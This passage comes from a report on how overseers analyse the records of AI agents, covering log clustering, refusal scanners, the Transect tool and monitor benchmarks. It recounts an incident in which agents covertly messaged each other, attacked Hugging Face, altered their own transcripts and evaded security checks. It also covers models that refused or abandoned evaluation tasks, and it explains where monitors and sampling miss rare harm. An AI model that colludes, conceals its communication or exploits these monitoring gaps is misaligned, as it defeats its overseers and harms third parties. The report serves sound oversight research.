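Agreement between runs also doesn't mean that they succeeded. For one model, which completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, agreement on outcomes had an AUROC of 0.34, which is worse than guessing. Most comparisons were between two failed runs, and runs can fail in the same way.

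*Divergent Paths* provides some evidence that text embeddings contain information about whether a run succeeded. It embedded the actions and observations in each run and trained simple classifiers to separate successful runs from failed ones. For each combination of model and benchmark, the best classifier had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.95. But each classifier needed about 33 runs of the same task with known outcomes, and it worked only for that task. An overseer looking for an unknown kind of misbehaviour has no labelled runs to train on.

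*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) compares agents without running them, by calculating how likely each agent would be to take the actions in a shared set of recorded runs. The paper acknowledges that agents with similar likelihoods may behave differently when run, because their own actions could lead them into situations that the recorded runs don't cover.

None of these studies directly measures how well similar text indicates similar behaviour. Yang and colleagues compare models instead of single runs, while the other studies predict success or compare likely actions. A direct test would measure how similar the text is in many pairs of runs and compare that with independent records of what each run read, changed and sent. The size of the gap between similarity in text and similarity in behaviour is still unknown, and it probably varies between tasks.

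### Keeping the parameters that matter

The simplest remedy is to keep sensitive values when grouping lines. According to Ma and colleagues' review, parsers typically output a list of parameters along with each template, so the values are often available even if later steps don't use them.

Keeping every path would put almost every line in its own cluster. A compromise is to replace each path with its category:

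- A and B: `read file [task folder] ok [*] bytes`
- C: `read file [admin folder] ok [*] bytes`
- D: `run shell cat [admin folder] exit [*]`

This separates C from A and B, but C and D still have different templates. Someone also has to choose the categories in advance and update them when the task changes. DeepLog's parameter checks don't need categories, but they work mainly for quantities. Paths and host names can also be private, so keeping them means restricting who can read the logs.

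Having a language model read the original lines needs no categories but takes much longer. In the efficiency test by Peng and colleagues, their faster method took 0.23 seconds per line with the full-precision version of Mistral-7B. At that speed, processing 900,000 lines one after another would take more than two days. Drain would take less than a minute at the speed it reached on the HDFS log.

### Translating actions into effect records

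An effect record describes an action in a fixed set of fields, whichever tool the agent used. Lines C and D could both become:

`read | /home/admin/keys.txt | success | outside task folder`

Software can then group them by exact matching, and A and B get different records. A separate field can name the tool for reviewers who need it.

KRONE does something similar when it identifies the component, action and outcome in each template. The language model only has to process each template once, but the templates don't contain the parameters, so A and C would get the same description. An effect record has to include values from the original line.

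Someone must write translation rules for every tool and update them when the tool changes. This is easy for a tool that only reads files, but much harder for a shell, which accepts almost any command. A language model can translate unfamiliar commands, but it can make mistakes, and it can't determine what an unseen script did.

Common formats can also exclude records. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) presents a dataset of 345,667 agent runs from 21 benchmarks in one format. The dataset leaves out runs whose agent software the researchers couldn't identify, records that contain only results, and runs with several agents or branches. These exclusions are reasonable for research, but an overseer can't ignore a run just because it doesn't fit the format.

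Very general descriptions leave out what an action was done to. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes each coding run with 12 numbers, covering things like edits, tests, errors and repetition. These can be used to compare agents that write very differently. But they don't show which file an agent opened, so reading the keys would look like reading any other file.

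### Operating-system records and outcome checks

The operating system can record which files a process opened, which programs it started and which servers it contacted. For `python3 report.py`, these records would show the 300 files and the connection, both of which are missing from the agent's own log. They would also show that the Python command assembling the path from two pieces opens the same file as C and D.

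These records are hard to link to an agent's steps, and they are large and contain a lot of routine activity. For example, Python opens many of its own library files when it starts. The records also don't show why the agent acted. If a script uses an encrypted connection, the records show which server it contacted but not what it sent.

Another approach is to check the result of a run. If an agent was supposed to change a booking, software can compare the database before and after. This doesn't depend on wording, and it catches an agent that reports a change it never made. But it detects only changes, and reading the key file doesn't change it, so C and D would pass the check. Two runs can also leave identical databases even though one of them sent customer data to an outsider.

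Where software can't inspect the result directly, a language model can read two transcripts and judge whether they had the same outcome. Bouchard and Chauhan checked this method against the actual state of the databases for 1,365 pairs of runs. The model had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.93, so 12% of the pairs it would merge had different outcomes, and it would split 7% of the pairs that had the same outcome.

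This cost about $0.002 for the three comparisons in each task. At that price, comparing all 5 billion pairs in a collection of 100,000 runs would cost more than $3 million. Software could use text similarity to choose which pairs to compare, but it would miss pairs of runs that had the same outcome but different wording.

### When comparing text is enough

Comparing text takes much less work than these alternatives and works on almost any log, including old records from systems that no longer exist. It needs no access to the agent's software or the operating system.

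Grouping log lines by similar text is often enough for repeated faults, because the same fault usually makes a program print the same message. In the part of the Thunderbird log that Wittkopp and colleagues studied, 226,071 of the 226,287 anomalous lines had the same template. In Spirit, two templates, both about a disk drive, covered 99.4% of 764,891 anomalous lines. A reviewer could learn about nearly all of these anomalies by reading three templates.

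These logs probably make text look like a more reliable guide to behaviour than it is for agents. Experts labelled the lines by hand, presumably relying largely on the wording, so their labels would tend to agree with it. The anomalies are also machine faults, which are unlikely to take a different form each time, whereas an agent that meets an obstacle may try several commands until one works.

A reviewer can combine the two approaches with little extra work. Software can group the lines by template to deal with repeated faults, and keep an index of every file, server and account named in them. In the example, looking up `/home/admin/keys.txt` in that index would return both lines C and D, even though no template or word pair connects them.

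## Reading the records of AI agents

Looking up a path in an index is a form of keyword search. Investigators of AI agents have relied on such searches and on classification much more than on clustering. The three methods need different things from the investigator:

- Keyword search finds text that the investigator already knows, such as `keys.txt`.
- Classification sorts records into categories that the investigator has defined. A language model that looks for access to credentials might also recognise a key file with a different name.
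- Clustering needs neither keywords nor categories, but someone then has to work out what each group means.

### Refusals in 6,390 transcripts

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wanted to know whether pass rates on its cybersecurity tasks reflected what the models could do. It ran agents based on nine models from two companies. Each agent attempted each of 71 tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts in total. In each task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, and enter it with a submission tool. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag, used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

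The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks and noted what went wrong. They then counted messages and tool calls in all the transcripts, searched for key phrases, and had a language model check some of the messages.

Counting revealed the most serious fault. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, which the Institute calls B4, were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually entered this refusal in the submission tool, as if it were a flag, and called the tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Software that records only tool names would count each of these refusals as another guess. B4 had not really tried the task in at least 30% of its attempts, so its pass rate is a poor measure of its abilities.

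Other models gave up more gradually. Three of them called fewer tools as their messages grew longer. Their median message was nearly 1,000 characters, compared with 100 or less for the rest. One ended by thanking its user and saying goodbye. The AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the study, reports that two agents called a tool in less than half of their turns, although they had been told to call one in every turn.

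To measure how often models gave up, the researchers had GPT-4.1 read one message at a time and decide whether it contained a given statement, such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided", or an equivalent. This gave more reliable results than reading whole transcripts, which they had tried first. Checking 90 failed attempts for one statement cost about £30. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100, or somewhat less because successful attempts were shorter.

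The keyword search and the language model measured refusals differently, so their results for B5, the newest model from the same company as B4, are not directly comparable. The keyword search counted transcripts with at least one match, and found a standard refusal phrase in 10% of them and a usage-policy warning in 31%. The language model found almost no refusals, but its figure is the share of messages in a small selection of tasks. A transcript with one refusal in 300 messages counts fully in the first measure but has a refusal rate of only 0.3% in the second.

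The study has several limitations, most of which the AI Security Institute acknowledges. The researchers had no fixed procedure for reading transcripts by hand. The language model processed only some of the transcripts, excluding tool calls and reasoning, and could find only statements on its list. The researchers spot-checked its answers but did not measure its precision or recall. They did not test whether the models would have solved more tasks without the refusals. The models date from February 2024 to May 2025, and the newest ones rarely gave up, so the rates may not apply to current models.

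None of this involved clustering. Reading, counting and keyword searches found the main faults, and classification measured how often models gave up.

### How to validate a scanner

The Institute has since worked with Meridian Labs, a software developer, on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that can run scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel. According to the AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it includes ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model knows it is in a test, and for attempts to use tools that are unavailable. In April 2026, Dubois and colleagues set out a workflow for it with seven steps:

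1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Organise the transcripts in a database.
3. Explore them, partly by reading some by hand.
4. Turn the purpose into a question about specific signals.
5. Write a scanner for those signals.
6. Validate the scanner.
7. Use the results to flag problems or for statistical analysis.

After their keyword scanner missed many refusals, Dubois and colleagues wrote one that uses a language model. It sorts each transcript into one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (the agent avoids the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. The scanner reads whole transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials, the scanner sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task in the transcript instead of grading the transcript, so they advise marking clearly where the transcript begins and ends. They also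 recommend that scanners cite the relevant passage, since scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the transcript.

To validate a scanner, people label a sample of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers, and then compare their labels with the scanner's. The sample should include every category, uncertain cases, and some transcripts that the scanner did not flag. For subjective qualities such as harmfulness, several people should label each transcript because they will often disagree. If the model changes, the whole scanner needs to be validated again.

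A sample like this needs careful arithmetic. Suppose a scanner flags 200 of 10,000 runs, and a reviewer reads 100 flagged and 100 unflagged ones. The behaviour occurs in 90 of the flagged runs and 2 of the unflagged ones. Within the sample, recall is 90 / 92 = 0.98. But the 100 unflagged runs represent 9,800, so the estimate for the whole collection is very different:

- cases found: 90% of 200 = 180
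- cases missed: 2% of 9,800 = 196
- recall: 180 / (180 + 196) = 0.48

Even if the reviewer found no missed cases among the 100 unflagged runs, as many as 3% of all unflagged runs could plausibly be missed cases. That would mean 294 missed cases and a recall of only 0.38. Ruling out low recall for rare behaviour can therefore require reading many more unflagged runs than flagged ones.

Dubois and colleagues validated their scanner on 400 transcripts. It had an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals and chose the right one of the four categories in 99.0% of cases. The paper names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the model behind the scanner, so it is unclear which one the scores describe. A researcher on the project labelled the validation set, which the team considered acceptable because refusals are fairly easy to recognise. Scores would probably be lower for subtler behaviour.

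After looking at the results, the team extended the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task by claiming it is unsolvable. They then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. This can show whether the change worked as intended, but only new transcripts can show how well the scanner works in general. The paper also leaves open how large a validation set should be and how much worse scanners perform on longer transcripts.

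### A run of 13 million tokens in Transect

The refusal scanner gives each transcript one label, which is too little for a run that lasts for days and involves many agents. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for such runs, built on Inspect Scout. The tool places everything it extracts from a run on one timeline, with links to the original text.

Their example, published in October 2026, is a single run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper about it. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent delegated. The agent launched sub-agents 79 times, and a human operator sent it 57 messages, mostly to sort out permissions and other practical problems.

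Transect uses two kinds of scanner. Structural scanners copy facts from the record, such as when a sub-agent started or how many tokens it used. Judged scanners use a language model to assign categories that the analyst defined in advance. One judged scanner labels sub-agents according to the main agent's instructions, so the label describes what a sub-agent was supposed to do, not necessarily what it did.

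The language model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs with one main activity. It labelled only two as "Hypothesising", compared with 56 as "Reflecting". In a separate breakdown by activity, writing and reviewing the paper used 10.7 million of the 14.5 million tokens, while thinking of solutions used about 22,000. The agent may have spent little effort on new ideas. But because each output could have only one label, an output that contained a hypothesis and also described an experiment might have counted only as experiment design. Pilditch and colleagues mention both explanations and can't decide between them from the labels alone.

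The timeline also helps reviewers trace work between agents. A structural scanner found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written. Two thirds involved the folder for the paper, so a reviewer could look there first. These records don't show whether the second agent used what it read, and the purpose of 558 of the file accesses remained unclear.

This work relied mostly on classification and counting. Clustering would have grouped the 580 outputs without predefined activities, but it might have grouped them by subject instead. Without a predefined "Hypothesising" category, a reviewer also couldn't have noticed that almost no outputs belonged in it.

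### Why agreement between judges isn't proof

To test the activity labels, Pilditch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 classify every output five times. All five labels matched for about 82% of the outputs. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but they could still be wrong, because the model can repeat the same mistake. For example, if it labelled every new hypothesis as reflection, all five labels would match and the timeline would show almost no hypotheses.

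Suppose a model labels each output five times, choosing between two labels, and each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, all five answers would be wrong for only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of outputs. If the model always repeated its mistakes, all five would be wrong for 20% of outputs, and the five answers would always agree. Five answers from the same model with the same instructions are probably closer to the second case.

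Transect can also use several models as judges. This helps if they make different mistakes, but they may share errors from similar training data, and they will all follow a poor definition of a category. In this run, the judge was the same model as the agent. Dubois and colleagues cite research showing that models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

Testing whether the labels are correct requires a independent comparison, such as labels from experts who haven't seen the model's answers. Pilditch and colleagues had none for this run. They did, however, look up the references in the agent's paper in public registries. They confirmed 20 of 46, found matching titles for another 8 and could not confirm the remaining 18. In a human-written paper on the same problem, they could not confirm 4 of 69. An unconfirmed reference may still be real, but this check doesn't depend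 on a model's opinion of the transcript.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately, but found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages this way, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

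*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices to find out what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

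#### From 20 million entries to messages and files

The part of the package store that served as the message board contained about 20 million entries. Agents began their messages with `zz`, apparently because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages at the top. Keeping only entries with this prefix left 1.2 million, or 6%.

The investigators also worked with an OpenAI researcher to check the other 18.8 million entries. These did not look like deliberate messages, but a random sample suggested that over 90% were related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks. The prefix was therefore a good filter for finding messages, but using it to find cheating would have missed many relevant entries.

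Most of the remaining entries were pieces of files, since agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries. The investigators used text patterns to find numbered pieces, put them in order, joined them and tried to decode the result. This produced 4,489 complete files and 1,366 that were incomplete or damaged. Further patterns sorted the messages, mostly by their first word after the prefix:

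| Type | Entries | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of files | 1,048,169 | numbered parts of a series |
| Information or ideas | 37,597 | starts with `REPLY`, `ANSWER` or `INFO` |
| Questions or requests | 19,327 | starts with `ASK` or `REQ` |
| Results | 6,753 | starts with `RESULT` or `DONE` |
| Coordination | 3,854 | starts with `HOLD` or `PLAN` |
| Automated logs | 3,146 | fixed format of a particular script |
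| Uncategorised | 81,751 | none |

Wijk and colleagues identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. The message rows in the table add up to about 70,700 entries, presumably because some messages took up more than one entry.

Simple patterns worked well here because the agents had adopted common conventions, similar to the fixed wording of a program's log. But the opening word doesn't always describe the whole message, so a reply that ends with a request counts only as information. Some patterns were also unreliable. The investigators expect that most of the 351 entries in one small category of automated messages are false positives. AI agents had written most of the patterns, and the investigators did not have time to inspect each one.

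The board was also incomplete, because agents exchanged messages in other parts of the package store and on outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages in the package store, and the investigators' own searches suggest that little of the relevant communication took place elsewhere.

#### Two selections of transcripts

The messages alone were hard to interpret. For example, the investigators first thought that "PHASEONE" was a phase of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. To understand the messages, they needed the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them.

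OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web addresses and the vulnerabilities the agents used. To check how complete this selection was, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in the selection. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

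For the third visit, OpenAI searched for the message board's address instead and found 1,196 transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300 when combined with the first selection. The investigators again took 100 random messages, and an AI agent searched exhaustively for their origin. It traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a particular agent, but could not identify the author of the remaining one.

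| | First selection | Final collection |
|---|---|---|
| Search | signs of the intrusion | the board's address, plus the first selection |
| Transcripts | about 285 | about 1,300 |
| Result of tracing | roughly 30% of activity related to the attack | 93 of 100 messages traced to the exact action |

The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only messages about the attack and the second covers messages of all kinds. With a sample of 100, the true share of traceable messages could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. But the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

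The board's address was a better search term because agents had to use it to take part, whatever they wrote about. However, OpenAI's first list of search terms also included the address, so the choice of terms can't fully explain why the first selection was so small. OpenAI may have combined the terms or narrowed the results further.

Many transcripts in the final collection still lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its working environment had reset. Some agents had also altered parts of their own transcripts. An early search for deception missed these alterations, but a later, more specific search found them.

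The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from times in the tools' replies, such as the output of a command that prints the date. When they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them from the others, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the largest error was about nine hours, and the test mostly covered places with many known times nearby. The order of events is therefore uncertain where few times are known.

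#### Twelve searches with a language model

Most of the transcripts were very long, often with many millions of tokens, so three people could read only a small part. They had GPT-5.6 Sol run twelve searches over the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour. For every stretch of transcript that fitted in a context window, the model listed relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. AI agents then read the entries with the highest ratings and some random ones, and wrote reports for the investigators. Some of the searches were:

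| Search | Result |
|---|---|
| Taking part in the attack | about 700 agents |
| Communicating outside the board | several other channels |
| Changing or deleting messages | some attempts, no known success |
| Alerting people to the misconduct | ten matches, of which three to six were genuine; no agent acted |
| Attacking others on the way to Hugging Face | no other major targets besides OpenAI, but the investigators read the analysis quickly |
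| Large joint projects | analysis largely unread |
| Team structures | analysis largely unread |
| Evading security checks | final analysis largely unread; the investigators used examples from an earlier version |

The searches also missed some cases. The search for other communication channels missed one that the search for changed or deleted messages found. Overlapping searches can therefore catch what a single search misses, but they won't find a case that all of them miss. The investigators spot-checked the results, which is weaker validation than Dubois and colleagues recommend.

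To find out what the agents were working on, the investigators also classified messages by project. GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most important messages that each agent wrote or read and described their context. An AI agent drew up 56 categories from the investigators' notes and refined them using the messages. A second model then assigned each message to one category. The investigators combined these categories into broader groups, partly because the second model could not reliably distinguish two of the agents' main aims.

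Before this step, the software had collected about 110,000 apparently different messages, well above the actual total. Many were probably messages that agents had tried and failed to post. Wijk and colleagues still consider this collection reasonably representative of the board.

#### Depending on AI analysts

The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of calls to a model, paid for with API credits that OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, although the total also includes work on the message board. By the third visit, OpenAI let them process up to 400 million tokens a minute. Few other overseers would have access to these resources.

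The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often did not highlight the most important findings. They also made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysts could also be too sympathetic to the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as harmless. The first analyst did not make clear that this description was deceptive. A second analyst thought the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Such errors, like misleading cluster labels, are hard to catch.

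GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they can't rule this out and doubt they would have detected it. They also say an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

### Why investigators made little use of clustering

The Hugging Face investigation used keyword searches to select the messages and transcripts, text patterns to sort the board, and classification to find particular kinds of behaviour. Wijk and colleagues use the word "clustered" for one step, in which they sorted a coordinating agent's assignments into six broad groups. They appear to have grouped the assignments by meaning, without calculating distances between texts.

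One reason is that the investigators began with specific questions, such as whether the agents had worked together, which classification answers more directly than clustering does. They also had two clues, the prefix and the board's address, that made keyword searches unusually effective. Agents hiding their messages from people could have avoided a common prefix, and there would have been no shared address to search for if the agents had never communicated.

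Clustering would be more useful for behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. The investigators asked an AI agent to search the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims were wrong, but the investigators considered the examples it found of conflict between agents worthwhile. Docent and hierarchical summarisation would also have let them start with fewer assumptions.

The 81,751 uncategorised entries would be a good test of clustering. Most appear to be pieces of files, but the investigators believe that a few thousand are messages that fit none of their patterns. Clustering could separate the two and group the messages. Reviewers could then check those groups for anything the other methods had missed.

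## How reviewers use and test the summaries

A high effort reduction doesn't show that reviewers reach the right conclusions. Testing that requires giving people the shortened records and scoring their answers.

### Studies with traces, logs and alerts

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested VibeTrace, which displays a coding agent's run as a visual trace. Participants answered ten questions about parts of real coding sessions, using either VibeTrace or the ordinary logs of OpenCode, a coding agent. With VibeTrace, they answered 95% of the questions correctly and took 44 seconds on average, compared with 76% and almost 100 seconds with the logs.

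*AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar result for another viewer. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent spent its time and which files it produced. They were right 93% of the time with this viewer and 80% with an existing one. They were also faster, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the five types of question.

Both papers tested their own tools, and the participants knew what to look for, whereas an overseer often has to notice something nobody has asked about. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies. Participants missed errors when the display listed and summarised an agent's steps, and long records overwhelmed them. Many carried out the task themselves in a browser, which is a good check but saves little time.

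User ratings are weaker evidence. Five people who tried the viewer in *TraceView* (2026) gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs, but at least one gave its graph the lowest possible rating for being interpretable without guessing.

The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes the largest trial, in which Microsoft tested its Security Copilot assistant for security alerts on 149 novice analysts. Those with the assistant were 25.9% faster and 7% more accurate, and did 46.2% better at summarising incidents. But Microsoft was evaluating its own product, the trial was unblinded, and nobody has independently replicated it. The survey also lists studies in which language models reduced investigation time by 37% and reporting time by 58%, but these figures don't measure whether the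 conclusions were correct.

### Confident reviewers who missed defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people overseeing a programming agent. The participants reviewed code and test results rather than logs, so the findings apply to logs only by analogy.

Each participant had six short Python tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct; in two, it failed a test that the participant could see; and in two, it passed the test but contained a silent defect. The instructions warned that the test covered only basic functions. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

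Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. Most of them did some checking, but it often stopped short of what was necessary:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

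They fixed the other two defects without such a targeted check. In five cases, participants had the evidence in front of them but did not understand what it meant.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had resolved a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases with an unresolved defect, the participant rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for resolved ones. Time spent was a better indicator, at 5.8 minutes for missed defects and 10.8 for resolved ones, though part of that difference may be the time it took to fix the code.

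Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Practice may explain part of that improvement.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The tasks were short, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall rate of 39% may not hold elsewhere.

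A log summary that mentions no problems could affect reviewers the same way a passed test does. Opening one typical run from a cluster is a generic check, like rerunning the supplied example.

### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers rarely watched an agent's action logs or reasoning while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed them. Some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

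The developers did most of their review afterwards, and it concerned the agent's code. Many treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries of changes and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer trusted a result more if two different agents agreed on it. But how they reviewed depended on the stakes, and another developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system.

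Twelve of the 17 people worked at the same company, and they generally gave agents small tasks, which makes watching the logs less necessary. The findings may not apply to agents that run for days.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, also found that logs are only one of several sources practitioners use to understand agents. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115. Practitioners relied mainly on what they could see, including outputs, changed files, logs and reasoning, and were less sure about activity they couldn't see. How closely they checked depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task.

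Asking people to approve each action doesn't guarantee careful review. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When the agent went beyond its authority, a person had usually approved the action explicitly.

### Whether the important decisions are surfaced

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in 72% of the failed runs it examined, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. A summary could help a reviewer by pointing to it, but a label alone may not be specific enough. The study labelled 44 runs "incorrect verification", but their errors had five different origins, including wrong decisions, invented facts and misread tool output, and a reviewer would have to check something different for each origin.

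AgentMonBench tests whether a monitor can find the decisions that a user should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built it from three sets of 100 examples:

- **FeedbackTrace** consists of records of real sessions with coding agents. Each record stops just before the user objected to something the agent had decided, and the monitor has to identify that decision.
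- **SpecGAP** consists of software projects whose task descriptions lack some requirements. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers.
- **SilentSwap** consists of projects with five planted changes each. All existing tests still pass, but the code no longer does what its description specifies.

Only FeedbackTrace tests log reading, since the other two concern code. The monitors were eight language models, so the results don't show how well people would do with the same material.

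Sun and colleagues compared the original records with a version that groups related evidence. For session records, their software groups each user request with the agent's actions and replies, and arranges these groups by task. On FeedbackTrace, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions with the original records and in 37% to 61% with the grouped ones. Grouping raised this percentage for all eight models.

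Long records were harder in a comparison of three models, where the average score fell from 67% for the shortest third of the original records to 42% for the longest third. Grouping raised the score for the longest third to 53%. The longest record had about 327,000 tokens, far fewer than the 13 million in the run that Transect analysed.

In these tests, the monitor knew that every session contained a decision worth checking. Sun and colleagues therefore also tested three models on 50 sessions that contained one and 50 that did not:

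| Model | Records | Sessions correctly flagged | Sessions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | original | 90% | 88% |
| | grouped | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | original | 50% | 40% |
| | grouped | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | original | 46% | 36% |
| | grouped | 54% | 16% |

Luna flagged nearly everything. GLM-5.3 with grouped records was much more selective but missed almost half of the relevant sessions. If relevant sessions were rare, most of GLM-5.3's alarms would be false, as with anomaly detectors.

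The correct answers in FeedbackTrace come from users' objections, so the test leaves out decisions that no user noticed, which would probably worry an overseer most. SilentSwap includes hidden changes, but the monitors were told that each project had exactly five. Even so, the best score for explaining what had changed was 0.73 out of 1.

### Auditing the groups nobody opens

A reviewer can learn something about unopened groups by reading a random sample from them. Suppose the groups contain 100,000 runs, and the reviewer reads 300 and finds none that are harmful. If the harmful share is p, the chance of this is about (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5%:

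p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A quick approximation is 3 divided by the sample size. The reviewer can be fairly confident that at most about 1% of the 100,000 runs are harmful, but that could still be 1,000 runs.

The reviewer can learn very little about rare events from the sample. If 10 of the 100,000 runs are harmful, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including any of them. The reviewer would almost always find nothing, just as if there were no harmful runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 26,000 runs, which would take more than 2,100 hours at five minutes each.

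The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every harmful run. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved only 39% of silent defects. If reviewers recognised the same share of harmful runs, the bound would rise from 1% to about 2.5%. The sample must also be random, so reading the most typical run in each cluster gives no such bound. 300 lines from a handful of runs are much weaker evidence than 300 separate runs.

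Sampling by cluster works better if the harmful runs form small clusters of their own. Suppose the 100,000 runs fall into 20 large clusters of 4,950 runs and 200 small ones of five. The reviewer could read one random run from each of the 220 clusters and choose the other 80 at random. The chance of finding at least one harmful run then depends on where the ten are:

| Location of the 10 harmful runs | 300 at random | One per cluster plus 80 at random |
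|---|---|---|
| Two small clusters of their own | 3% | 100% |
| Spread over the large clusters | 3% | 1% |

Sampling by risk can help in both cases. Suppose a rule that checks for access to files outside the task folder marks 2,000 runs, including eight of the ten harmful ones. Reading 300 of the marked runs then has a 73% chance of finding at least one harmful run. If the rule were unrelated to harm, the chance would be about 3%, the same as for a random sample. It would be lower still if the agent avoided the behaviour that triggers the rule. Reading only marked runs gives no information about the other 98,000, so it makes sense to reserve part of the reading time for a random sample.

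### Planting known cases

To test whether the whole process would catch a rare case, which sampling can't show, teams can place known cases in the records and count how many the reviewer sees and judges correctly. It is best to stage the behaviour in a real agent run, so that the test includes the software that collects the logs.

Suppose a team plants 50 runs in which an agent reads a key file, and follows them through the process:

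- 35 are in a group that the software flags
- 28 of those appear in a summary with the key file mentioned
- a reviewer opens 24 of those
- the reviewer judges 18 of those correctly

The process caught 18 of the 50 cases, a recall of 36%, although no single step lost more than 30% of the cases it received. The counts also show where improvements would help most. With only 50 cases, the true recall could plausibly be from 24% to 50%. Even if reviewers had caught all 50, the process could still miss up to about 6% of such cases.

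Planted cases also need checking. SilentSwap confirmed that the planted change had the intended effect by requiring a separate test to pass without the change and fail with it. For logs, someone should confirm that the staged behaviour took place and that no irrelevant detail, such as an unusual account name, gives it away.

Results from planted cases apply only to the kinds of behaviour somebody thought to plant. Frequent planted cases could also make reviewers more alert than usual, as a recent visible failure seemed to do in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Spreading the cases thinly over normal work would be more realistic but would take longer.

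### Asking reviewers to reconstruct a run

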